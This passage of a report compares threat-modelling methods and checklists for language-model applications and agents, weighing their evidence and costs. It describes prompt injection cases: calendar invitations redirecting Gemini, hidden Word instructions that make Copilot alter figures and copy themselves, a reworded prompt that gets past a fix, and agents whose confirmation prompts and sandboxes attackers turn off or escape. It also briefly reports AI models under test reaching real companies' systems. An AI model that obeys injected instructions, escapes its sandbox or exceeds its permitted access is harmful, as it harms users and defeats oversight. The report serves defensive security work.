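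The positive results also need some caution, because a category counts as covered if the method points to it anywhere in the system, whether or not an attack would work there. For example, all three methods report poisoning at every incoming data flow, although the firm doesn't train a model. The comparison doesn't count false alarms, so a method that flagged every category everywhere would get a perfect score.

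Another limitation is that the scores only measure how well each method reproduces OWASP's list of threats. A method isn't penalised for missing a threat that OWASP also left out, or credited for finding a real one that OWASP missed. ThreatFinderAI draws on another OWASP catalogue, so it may miss some of the same threats as the list. To learn how much the methods miss in total, someone would have to compare their output with the flaws that testers or attackers later find in the same system.

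### What the firm's developers thought

Seven of the firm's developers rated the methods on seven criteria, including usefulness and effort. ThreatFinderAI got the highest average rating on every criterion. All three methods did worst on threats that involve people's behaviour, such as trusting the model's output too much.

The developers considered prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information the most valuable findings. One said of leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". Before adopting a method, they wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to their task-tracking software.

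However, the developers only read a report on the results and hadn't applied any of the methods themselves, so their ratings of effort are guesses. The report also showed how each method had done against OWASP's list, which may have influenced their ratings. The developers were seven colleagues at one firm and may not be typical of developers elsewhere. Their preference for ThreatFinderAI is therefore weak evidence that it is the best method.

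### Hours and overlooked threats in ordinary software

The best figures on how much effort threat modelling takes come from ordinary software. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), 57 master's students used STRIDE on a system for publishing digital newspapers. They worked in teams of three to five, after three lectures of two and a half hours each.

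In the first two years of the study, ten teams spent an average of 25 person-hours each. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour of looking, but writing up the threats took as long as finding them, so the overall rate was 0.9 an hour.

In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Their diagrams were more than three times as large, and the teams spent an average of 74 person-hours.

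| Measure | First two years (41 students) | Third year (16 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per hour, without the write-up | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Incorrect share of reported threats | 19% | 24% |
| Overlooked share of known threats | 64% | 69% |

The teams' results varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 threats and overlooked 2, although it also reported 15 incorrect ones, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. In the first two years, teams that spent more time didn't find more correct threats, so a manager can't assume that more hours will fix a poor analysis.

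The "known threats" again come from a published list. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as overlooked if it was in STRIDE's catalogue and applied to the system, but the team's report gave no example of it. Some of the overlooked threats may have been unimportant, and the figures don't cover threats missing from the catalogue. Experienced analysts might also do better than students. More worrying for beginners, the students didn't seem to realise how much they had missed.

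Their analysis still appears to have improved the design. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams assumed users would log in somehow. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and a way for customers to recognise the real system. This comparison is informal, and the teams also knew the system better by then.

*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports higher rates from a shorter exercise. Teams that checked a diagram element by element took 2.3 hours on average and found 2.5 correct threats an hour. Teams that checked the interactions between elements took 1.9 hours and found 3.6 an hour, but the rates in this second group varied so much that chance could explain the difference. Both rates are per team, so the rate per person may be much lower.

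### Finding the threats that matter

A long list of threats is little help if it omits the serious ones. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of STRIDE at two companies in the car industry, again on ordinary software. In the standard version, a team works through every element of the diagram and rates the threats at the end. In eSTRIDE, the team rates the assets first and then follows only the important ones through the diagram.

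One of the systems updates the software in a truck. A tampered update could be dangerous, but a leaked one does little harm, so an eSTRIDE team can skip threats that would only disclose the software.

The study had 15 participants. Most of those at the first company had security training, while those at the second were beginners. At each company, a different team used each version, and all the teams worked on the same system.

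| Team | Time | Correct threats | Incorrect threats | High-priority threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, standard STRIDE | 3 h 50 min | 12 | 15 | 4 |
| Trained, eSTRIDE | 5 h 10 min | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Beginners, standard STRIDE | 7 h | 40 | 12 | 6 |
| Beginners, eSTRIDE | 5 h 45 min | 32 | 14 | 15 |

In total, 23 of the 45 correct threats from the eSTRIDE teams were high priority, compared with 10 of 52 from the standard teams. The eSTRIDE teams spent their time on more serious problems, which supports MATRA's practice of asking about harm before looking for attacks. They weren't consistently faster, and they didn't find the important threats any sooner. With only one team in each row, the difference in high-priority threats could partly reflect who was on the team.

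These times are for whole teams and don't include the training day. Three people working for seven hours spend 21 person-hours, close to the 25 that Scandariato and colleagues measured.

The number of threats found per hour is a poor measure of quality. The beginners found about twice as many as the trained teams, partly because they rarely stopped to discuss whether an attack was feasible, whereas the trained teams sometimes got stuck in these discussions. Most of the trained standard team's 15 incorrect threats counted as incorrect only because the write-up was too vague to assess.

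The two lists for each system also had little in common. At the first company, the teams found 19 different threats between them, but only 6 were on both lists. At the second, 14 of 58 were on both. Some of the difference arises because the two versions of STRIDE direct attention to different places. Even so, a company that pays for one analysis should expect a second team to find threats that the first missed.

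### Do catalogues help beginners?

Scandariato's students overlooked most of the entries in their catalogue of threats. They rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty, so the instructions weren't the problem. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of entries overwhelmed the teams. The catalogue has up to 20 entries for denial of service alone, and the students missed almost three times as many of these threats as they found.

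A shorter catalogue doesn't necessarily solve this. In one experiment, nine pairs of students analysed a remotely operated air traffic control tower. Five pairs used a catalogue of 32 threats written for air traffic, and the other four used a general catalogue of 621. The students considered the specialised catalogue more useful, but independent experts saw no clear difference in the quality of their results. A similar experiment with 15 professionals didn't confirm that catalogues improve experts' work. Both experiments were too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

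Software can at least look up possible threats for the user. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* describes a test of ThreatFinderAI on a healthcare platform that trains AI models on patients' data. Four experts first surveyed the literature and identified 44 threats by hand. Seven people without security knowledge then analysed the same platform with the software. Four of them, including a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI, found all the relevant threats.

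This is a promising result for small firms, but the test was easier than it sounds because ThreatFinderAI's catalogue of 96 threats includes all 44 from the experts. A participant who accepted every entry would have matched all 44 and added 52 others. Participants still had to discard less relevant suggestions, which may be the harder part of the job for a team with little time, and the test doesn't measure how well they did this.

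### When most threats get a high rating

A threat model can find many threats and still leave a team unsure where to start. Nearly all of MATRA's scenarios for the booking business have the same impact rating, and nearly all the attacks in a risk assessment of Google's Gemini assistants have the same likelihood rating.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on these assistants. In a typical attack, someone sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim later asks Gemini about upcoming meetings, Gemini reads the instructions. In one case, Gemini then waited for the victim to say thank you and opened a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim to the attacker.

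To rank the attacks, Nassi and colleagues adapted an automotive security standard. They rate impact on four scales (financial, operational, safety and privacy) and use the highest rating. For likelihood, they average six factors: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and the victim's involvement. They score each factor from 0 (hardest for the attacker) to 3 (easiest) and rate an attack "very likely" if the average is 2.4 or more.

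Thirteen of the 14 attacks are "very likely", and the other one, phishing, is "likely". Impact therefore decides almost the whole ranking.

| Current risk | Attacks | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows at home, stealing emails, a worm that spreads by email | Medium |
| Very High | Stealing meeting details, phishing | Medium |
| High | Toxic content, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | Low |
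| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Very Low |
| Low | Disinformation | Very Low |

Nassi and colleagues say that 73% of the threats are High or above, but their list gives 10 out of 14, or 71%. The ranking is still useful because it has five levels, with no more than four attacks at any level. A team could reasonably start with the four Critical attacks.

The likelihood ratings are less informative, partly because averaging hides obstacles. Suppose an attack requires secret knowledge of how the assistant works, which scores 0, but is as easy as possible in every other way. Its average is

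(3 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 2.5

The attack would still count as "very likely" even if almost nobody could get that knowledge. MATRA avoids this by taking the lowest likelihood among the necessary steps.

The ratings with defences are fragile for a different reason. Nassi and colleagues propose measures such as asking the user to confirm actions and keeping the assistant's agents apart. They estimate that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors, expert skills, inside knowledge and months of preparation. The average falls to

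(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

This is just below 1.2, the boundary between "unlikely" and "moderately likely". If the attacker needed only a single server, the average would be 1.33, and the six most serious attacks would be High instead of Medium. With the defences in place, those six all share the same level, so the ranking no longer shows which to work on next. The scores are estimates for the defences that Nassi and colleagues proposed, not the ones Google has since added.

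Better scales won't help much if the people using them can't judge priorities. Tuma and colleagues compared their own priority ratings with those of the two standard STRIDE teams. The trained team gave the same rating as the researchers for 73% of its threats, and most of its errors were high-priority threats rated as medium. The beginners gave the same rating for only 32% and rated half of their threats too high. Beginners may therefore produce a list on which nearly everything looks urgent, even when the risks differ.

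Estimating losses in money can distinguish between risks rated at the same level. ThreatFinderAI can make these estimates. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* gives the example of a legal advice company that wants a language model to draft letters. The company gave ranges for how often each harm might occur in ten years and how much it would cost each time, and the software then simulated 100,000 outcomes.

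| Harm | Times in ten years | Cost each time (Swiss francs) | Middle result of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost customers | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 1.8 million |
| Legal dispute | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 290,000 |
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 140,000 |

Lost customers are clearly the biggest concern, which a list of "High" ratings might not have shown, but the amounts look too large. In a fifth of the simulations, lost customers cost more than 2.67 million francs, although five losses of 500,000 francs add up to only 2.5 million. The company could trust the order of the three harms more than the amounts, though both depend on guesses about events with very little history.

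### Can language models draft the threat model?

If most of the cost is people's time, a language model that drafts the analysis could make threat modelling affordable for many more teams. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this from a picture of the diagram. The system adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks on AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. Three models that can read images each list the threats, and a fourth model combines the lists.

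Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 artificial examples in less than half an hour. Before training, one model identified only prompt injection as a threat in a sample diagram. Afterwards, it also identified that an attacker could corrupt the agent's context or misuse its tools, and it suggested defences.

Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE identifies threats much more accurately, but they support this only with sample outputs and training curves, giving no figures for correct or missed threats and no comparison with a human analyst. The models also made larger errors on examples outside the training set. The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the models had partly memorised their training examples. Real diagrams are messier than artificial ones, so performance could drop further in practice.

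Later results are mixed. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight language models in 52 configurations on threats to 5G phone networks. The models had to assign threats to the STRIDE categories, which is easier than finding threats in a diagram. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and the researchers considered none of the gains sufficient for reliable threat modelling. They didn't compare the models with human analysts.

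*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) covers a related task, researching current attacks and attackers. It finds that language models can substantially reduce analysts' workload, but the models had trouble with triage, where they had to catch the important reports without letting through too many irrelevant ones. A language model that drafts threat models faces the same trade-off.

Even a model that finds nothing new could save time. Scandariato's students spent half their hours writing up threats they had already found, and language models are good at that kind of writing. The saving on the search itself depends on how long people take to check the model's suggestions. Suppose a model lists 100 threats, 30 of them are correct, and an analyst needs five minutes to check each one. The cost is

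100 × 5 / 30 ≈ 17 minutes per correct threat

This is about half the 33 minutes the students needed. If each check takes ten minutes, the advantage disappears. Stronger models should produce fewer false alarms, and a team can reduce the checking time by asking for the exact route of each attack through the diagram.

The calculation leaves out the threats that the model misses, which cost nothing until someone exploits them. Before relying on the model's drafts, a team could have it analyse a system that staff have already analysed by hand, then count the threats missing from each list.

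## Can a short design checklist stand in for a threat model?

A team can work through a short design checklist in an hour or less. The student teams who applied STRIDE to a newspaper system needed 25 person-hours on average. A good checklist for an AI agent identifies most of the design's dangerous features, but it doesn't show which of them matter most to a particular business or whether a proposed control would stop an attack.

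Recent AI checklists from Meta, OWASP and Adam Shostack differ mainly in how much thinking they leave to the team. Meta's has three conditions and a fixed rule, OWASP's two lists have ten risks each, and Shostack's has eight open-ended prompts.

### The Agents Rule of Two

The shortest of these checklists is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It concerns three properties that an agent can have:

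- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs, such as emails from strangers;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state (for example, by editing a record) or communicate externally.

Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session. A new session starts with none of the earlier text in the agent's context. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent shouldn't act on its own. At a minimum, a person has to approve its actions, or the team needs another reliable way to check them.

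The rule works because a typical theft by prompt injection needs all three properties. The attacker's text has to get in, the agent has to reach something valuable, and the result has to get out. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that a spam message could trick into forwarding the user's inbox. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or B by keeping it away from real private data. They can remove C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

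An agent's properties can also change partway through a session. For instance, it could browse the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. Human approval can fail too, because people sometimes confirm a warning without reading it.

### OWASP's two Top 10 lists

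A team that builds agents needs both OWASP's list for language-model applications and its list for agentic applications. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the language-model list treats the model as a component inside an application, and the agentic list as an actor with tools and memory. OWASP released a new edition of the language-model list in August 2026. The first agentic list came out in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors, according to OWASP (2025).

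| Number | Language-model applications | Agentic applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack: injected text redirects the agent's plans |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse: someone exploits the agent's credentials or delegated rights |
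| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: a plug-in or outside agent is unsafe |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution: the agent runs code that nobody intended |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning: false stored information affects later actions |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication: someone forges or alters messages between agents |
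| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures: one fault spreads through agents and other systems |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human–agent trust exploitation: people approve harmful actions because they trust the agent |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents: an agent acts harmfully outside its intended scope |

Each entry in the 2026 language-model list includes an explanation, attack scenarios and countermeasures, so a team that reads beyond the headings gets much more than ten warnings. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) matches most of its risks to a real case. Its example of goal hijack is EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot.

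The order of the language-model list is a weak guide to what a team should fix first. It is based mainly on practitioners' votes, which differ sharply from the incident records for some risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. Voters placed misinformation near the bottom, but the incident data placed it near the top, and it came seventh. Invicti thinks seventh is probably still too low, because a wrong answer can now lead an agent to take a wrong action.

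Excessive agency rose from sixth place in the previous edition to third. It means a system can do damage because it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

### PHANTOM-B

*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, July 2026) proposes eight prompts for the parts of a system that use a language model. Shostack wrote them for teams that call a model, whether they run it themselves or rent it, not for teams that train one.

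| Prompt | What the team asks |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | How could someone get their own instructions into the model? |
| Hallucination | What if the model's output is wrong more often than we hope? |
| Anthropomorphization | Are we treating the model as if it were a person? |
| Non-explainability | When will we have to explain an output, and to whom? |
| Training issues | What if the training data is bad, by accident or on purpose? |
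| Over-reliance | What does the model decide or control without a check? |
| Missing security engineering | Have we done the ordinary security work, including control over where data can go? |
| Biases | Which biases does the model have, and can we accept them in this use? |

Most of these problems can arise without an attacker. Anthropomorphization, for example, might lead a developer to write "do not reveal other customers' details" in the system prompt and trust the model to obey as an employee would. Non-explainability matters when a model screens job applicants and a rejected applicant asks why. Shostack warns that a model asked to explain its earlier decision will produce a plausible story instead of an accurate account, so the team needs other evidence.

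PHANTOM-B contains no defences, because Shostack thinks that other publications cover them well and that they change faster than the threats do. It also has no scale for rating the threats a team finds. The prompts fit on a wallet card. Shostack says in *Why PHANTOM-B?* that a team can apply them to any system with a language model in under an hour, but he gives no measurements to support that figure.

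### The argument over long catalogues

Shostack developed PHANTOM-B because he thinks long catalogues of AI threats take too much effort to use. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), his firm's summary of a conference talk, says that the catalogues require a lot of training, that many of their findings repeat ordinary security work, and that others are academic or impossible to act on.

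Dandy's *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* describes how engineers spend an afternoon on a catalogue, keep finding things they already knew from STRIDE, and lose interest in the work. Shostack's example of duplication comes from OWASP's previous list, which had separate entries for sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage. Both are cases of information disclosure, which STRIDE already includes.

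The difference in length is large. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, describe a catalogue with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. If a team spent five minutes on each item, the two approaches would take

8 prompts × 5 minutes = 40 minutes

112 subtechniques × 5 minutes ≈ 9 hours 20 minutes

Shostack relies on his experience with clients, including very large cloud companies and global banks. His firm has not published how many hours clients saved or how many threats they missed. The firm also sells training in threat modelling, and *Why PHANTOM-B?* advertises one of its courses, so it profits if people find his approach attractive. Independent evidence only partly supports him. Scandariato's students seemed overwhelmed by their long catalogue, but in the air traffic control experiment, experts saw no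 clear difference between the results from a catalogue of 32 entries and those from one of 621.

Chang and colleagues argue that existing frameworks such as MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's lists are too narrow, and that a team needs one structure covering attacks, harmful content and the supply chain. A company would pick the objectives that fit its industry, systems and appetite for risk, then look up the techniques under those, so it wouldn't have to test everything. This partly answers the complaint about time, although someone still has to know the catalogue well enough to choose the objectives.

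Cisco has an interest too, since it sells AI security products. Chang and colleagues compare five frameworks on seven dimensions and give their own framework full marks on all seven. Shostack rates PHANTOM-B as low effort to learn and use, and ATLAS as high effort on both. Each comparison uses criteria that its author chose, so neither helps much in deciding who is right.

MITRE's work on OpenClaw makes a better case for detail. In early 2026, MITRE mapped four incidents and demonstrations to ATLAS and identified seven new techniques. In one demonstration, a researcher found that one click on a malicious link could let an attacker change the agent's settings, turn off user confirmation prompts, escape the sandbox and run commands on the host computer. In another, a web page planted lasting instructions in the agent's future system prompts, after which the attacker could send the agent new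 commands from a remote server.

An attacker might switch off both the sandbox and human approval, which a developer relying on them would want to know. None of the three short checklists includes this risk. A very imaginative reader might infer it from the question "How could someone prompt inject?", but a catalogue entry on changing an agent's configuration makes it hard to miss.

A catalogue also gives investigators shared names for attack steps, so they can see which steps recur. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that the mapping revealed "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. A defence against one such technique could block several attacks.

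But the same investigation supports one of Shostack's complaints. MITRE lists the defences against changing the configuration and escaping the sandbox as still under investigation. In February 2026, the developer could have found both dangers in the catalogue, but no way to address them.

The two sides largely have different readers in mind. Shostack writes for product engineers with a deadline, while MITRE also serves specialists who track attackers and compare incidents. Long catalogues are also useful in threat modelling, because an analyst can look up only the techniques relevant to a given diagram. Van hamme and colleagues used ATLAS and OWASP's lists this way to build MATRA's attack trees, but they say such resources mainly describe classes of problems and don't show a business which ones threaten its own system.

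### The three checklists applied to the booking business

The solo developer's booking business is a useful test because MATRA has already shown what a longer analysis finds there. The comparison below is illustrative, not a published experiment, and another analyst could reasonably change some entries.

| Threat | Rule of Two | OWASP's lists | PHANTOM-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's email makes the agent steal records | Found | Found | Found |
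| Records still leave after the developer turns on the sandbox | Found only if the developer knows every outgoing channel | Types of channel found, but not their effect on the sandbox | Found only if the team traces where data can go |
| A web page makes the agent overload the database | Found in the current design, but can remain after a fix | Found | Found only through ordinary security work |
| The agent's wrong command cancels paid bookings | Not covered | Found | Found |

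The Rule of Two gives the quickest result. The agent reads strangers' emails, can open the customer database, and can send messages and change records. It has all three of the rule's properties, so the developer shouldn't let it run unsupervised. That takes about a minute to establish and is probably the most important thing to know about the system.

The rule is less reliable once the developer changes the design. Suppose they turn on the sandbox with no network access and conclude that the agent can no longer communicate externally. They would cross off C and consider the agent safe. But stolen data can still leave by email or in an image address that Telegram loads, so MATRA's risk score stays at 9.

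Meta hints at this risk in its travel assistant example, where it suggests blocking visits to web addresses that the agent has constructed itself. In the booking business, though, the Telegram app visits the address rather than the agent, so a developer who followed this advice literally could still overlook the leak.

The rule also doesn't prevent the database overload. If the developer actually removed C, the agent would satisfy the rule with A and B alone. But a malicious web page could still take down the booking platform by making the agent run an enormous query, which changes no records and sends nothing outside. OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption covers this problem.

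The rule does not cover the mistaken cancellation. If the developer stopped the agent from reading emails and web pages, it would have only B and C, and the rule would allow it to run without supervision. The agent could still send the wrong command, and human approval would help only if the developer noticed the error.

OWASP's lists handle accidents better. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, covers damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 edition advises minimising an agent's tools and their permissions. That advice leads fairly directly to the read-only database account that MATRA recommends.

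The 2026 list also comes close to covering the hidden channel. According to Invicti, improper output handling now includes apps that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output, which is how the Telegram leak works. A developer who read the full entry would have a good chance of spotting the leak. But this risk is tenth on the list, so a developer who stopped after the first five would not reach it.

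The larger problem is that almost everything on the two lists applies. The agent has memory, shell access, stored passwords, a third-party email plug-in and customers who trust its messages. Of the ten agentic risks, only insecure communication between agents is clearly irrelevant, because the business has just one agent. The developer gets more than a dozen warnings, in the order OWASP chose for applications in general.

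PHANTOM-B helps most with the cancellation. The question "What if the hallucinations exceed our hopes?" leads the developer to imagine a wrong database command, and the prompt on over-reliance leads them to ask whether anyone checks the command before it runs. For the outgoing channels, Shostack includes a question about where information can be disclosed. That is the right question, but to answer it the developer must find out which of OpenClaw's tools run outside the sandbox. The overload falls under missing security engineering, where the checklist refers the team back to methods such as STRIDE.

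None of the three checklists could have shown that the sandbox leaves all three of MATRA's published scores unchanged. To learn that, the developer has to list the routes to each harm and check which stay open after adding the sandbox.

### Prompts for thought and boxes to tick

The same checklist can produce very different results depending on how a team uses it. If the first item is prompt injection, a team that just wants to tick the box might write "Yes, we have a filter" and move on. If the team instead uses the item to ask how someone could inject instructions into its agent, it would list the support emails, their attachments, the web pages the agent reads and the add-ons it installs. This takes longer but gives the team four routes to examine.

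Shostack intends PHANTOM-B as a set of prompts rather than categories. A team starts from a general threat and looks for specific cases, and it doesn't matter if a case fits under two headings or none. For example, the mistaken cancellation could go under hallucination or over-reliance, but arguing about which is right would waste time the team could spend on the database permissions.

Checkboxes are useful when the question has a clear answer and the answer has a fixed consequence, as with the Rule of Two. A manager with forty agents could use it to find the ones that have all three properties, and two people would usually agree on the result. This consistency is hard to get from open-ended prompts, because an experienced engineer will think of more cases than a beginner.

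But a ticked box shows only that someone answered the question. Shostack describes a student on one of his courses who judged a diagram drawn by a language model to be "pretty good", although it had no trust boundaries and the class had just discussed why they matter. If "Do you have a diagram?" had been on a checklist, the student could have ticked yes. Similarly, the developer who crosses off C after turning on the sandbox has completed Meta's checklist but got the wrong answer.

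Shostack calls PHANTOM-B a threat modelling framework, and he expects teams to apply it to the relevant parts of a diagram as part of his four questions. It fits the definition of a design checklist equally well, because it is a short list that he fixed in advance for systems he has never seen. The two methods therefore differ in degree, depending on how closely the team examines its own system to answer each item. A team that discusses the eight prompts for an hour with a diagram can produce a small threat model, while one-word answers could describe almost any product with a language model in it.

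## How does each approach handle an AI failure nobody has listed?

When a failure fits none of a method's categories, threat modelling handles it somewhat better than triage guidelines do, because an analyst who starts from a harm can limit the damage without knowing what will cause it. With a triage guideline, the outcome depends on who reads the report. Both methods still rely on lists of known attacks, and the history of prompt injection gives a rough idea of how far those lists can fall behind.

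### Prompt injection and Microsoft's lists

Microsoft's triage document of November 2019 describes nine threats, and the design-review document describes eleven. Both follow the same taxonomy. The two extra threats are models that a malicious contractor has trained with a backdoor, and flaws in the ordinary software around the AI.

The closest match to prompt injection in either document is "neural net reprogramming", in which a specially crafted query makes a system do a task its creator never intended. Marshall and colleagues give the example of outsiders using a poorly protected facial recognition service to build a deepfake generator. They recommend stronger access controls and closing the offender's account. Neither measure would stop a prompt injection sent by email, because the assistant that reads the email acts for the victim from the victim's own account.

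Microsoft added the attack to its severity table on 8 August 2023, under the name "command injection". Microsoft explained that getting text into a prompt is a vulnerability only when the text substantially changes what the model does. The command could also be hidden in an image.

| Threat | November 2019 | August 2023 | Current table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stealing | Listed | Listed | Listed |
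| Membership inference | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Input perturbation | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Data poisoning | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Neural net reprogramming | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Prompt injection | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Extracting another user's input | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Extracting the system prompt | Not listed | Listed | Expressly not a vulnerability |

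Some gaps in the last two columns matter less than they seem, because Microsoft's AI table supplements its older tables. For example, Microsoft rates direct changes to a model's stored weights as ordinary tampering.

Prompt injection was public knowledge by 17 September 2022, when the programmer Simon Willison published a blog post arguing against using more AI to solve the problem. Bargury (2024) links to the post in the slides of a talk on attacking Copilot. People were already debating remedies when Willison wrote it, so the attack must be a little older. Microsoft's table therefore lagged behind public knowledge of the attack by at least 325 days.

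Microsoft's staff may well have rated reports case by case during this lag, so the lag doesn't prove that they mishandled them. It also doesn't prove that threat modelling would have been quicker. Microsoft never added prompt injection to the design-review document, so threat modelling did worse if we compare only the lists.

The general questions in the design-review document have remained more useful. Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to identify any action the product could take that would harm customers, and to ask how they would notice wrong outputs that cause no error message. In 2021, a team designing an email assistant could have answered by restricting where the assistant may send data, even if they had never heard of prompt injection.

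Even so, past incidents shaped these questions too. The reviewer on the Shostack + Friends Blog liked the mix of very general and very specific prompts, but noticed that three of the eight questions about customer harm concern trolling or bad publicity. The reviewer traced this to Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that internet users manipulated into posting abuse in 2016. The questions covered very little about bias, which was already a well-known problem in facial recognition and screening job applicants.

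### A report with no matching row

In March 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy reported to Microsoft a failure that fits none of the current rows well. He hid instructions in a Word document. When Copilot used that document as a source for a new report, it halved every financial figure and copied the hidden instructions into the report. That report could then corrupt the next one. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) notes that the instructions don't spread by themselves, because someone has to draft or edit with Copilot at each step.

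The closest row in Microsoft's table covers prompt injection that only influences the model's output, and its severity is left blank. The table doesn't mention instructions that copy themselves. Microsoft still confirmed the behaviour and deployed two mitigations, so its reviewers' discretion worked reasonably well. But Måløy couldn't have predicted that response from the table, and another company's reviewer could have read the blank cell as a reason to close the report. The Hacker News found no CVE entry or separate advisory for the flaw, so customers who rely on those sources might never hear of it.

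A company that uses Copilot could have prepared for the same harm in its own threat model. It might start from "the board receives a report with wrong figures" and decide someone must check them against the accounts. That check would catch wrong figures whether they came from hidden instructions, a mistake by the model or a typing error. The booking business's read-only database account works for the same reason.

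An analyst who starts from harms still needs a list of the routes to each one. Without it, they can't say how likely the harm is or which control is worth paying for. The routes come from published catalogues and from the diagram, which can be wrong.

The ChatMate attack shows the problem with diagrams. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how a malicious document gave an attacker a live channel to a victim's Copilot, which let the attacker send prompts, read the answers and decide what to ask next. Copilot runs code in a sandbox with no internet access, but the underlying machine did have access, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* (2026). An analyst who drew the sandbox as a sealed box would have missed that way out.

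### Harm without an attacker

The 2019 triage document by Marshall and colleagues deliberately excludes accidents. The taxonomy behind it lists eleven attacks and six kinds of unintended failure, but the document leaves out all six unintended failures. Microsoft kept this limit in its 2023 update, which counts a model's wrong answer as a security vulnerability only if someone can cause it consistently by altering a valid input.

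This division of labour is reasonable for a team whose job is to stop attackers, provided somebody else deals with accidents. Microsoft asks researchers to send out-of-scope problems to the product's own feedback channel, as they would with any other bug. A small company that copies the severity table may have no such channel, in which case nobody is responsible for dealing with the agent that cancels paid bookings by mistake.

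During security tests, a misconfigured server let Anthropic's models enter the systems of at least three real companies, according to Lupa.cz's *I Anthropicu omylem "utekly" AI modely na internet a hackly několik firem*. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, later reported that the incidents had gone further than the first accounts suggested. A severity table that begins each row with what an attacker can do has no natural place for incidents like these, which no attacker caused.

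MATRA handles accidents better because it treats them as a threat source like any other. An analyst using it could list "an agent under test reaches somebody else's system" as a harm and look for ways to prevent it, such as a firewall that the testers check before each run. That would work only if the analyst doubted the claim that the test machines were isolated.

### Behaviour that varies between runs

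A triager normally starts by reproducing the flaw, which is difficult when the same input triggers it only some of the time. Microsoft's 2024 rules for Copilot rewards required researchers to show that they could reproduce the flaw on the latest version of the product. OpenAI's 50% threshold is more explicit but excludes attacks that succeed less than half the time.

These rules work worst for rare errors. If an agent makes a particular error in one run out of fifty, a triager who tries ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it. The report then looks false, though the error may occur every day in a busy product.

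Triagers can accept reports of flaws that can't be exploited every time if their rules allow it. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a flaw that lets someone give a coding assistant instructions through a filename. Tenable rated it Medium and stated that the attack didn't succeed on every attempt. If triagers asked researchers how many times they tried an attack and how many times it worked, they could assess the report without requiring the attack to work every time.

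It is also hard to tell when such a flaw has been fixed. Microsoft's first mitigation for the Word attack blocked Måløy's original wording, but a reworded prompt got through. On 14 July 2026, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. A day later, Måløy had the attack working again on GPT-5.6 with modified instructions, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. A triager who closed the case after either fix would have closed it while the flaw could still be exploited.

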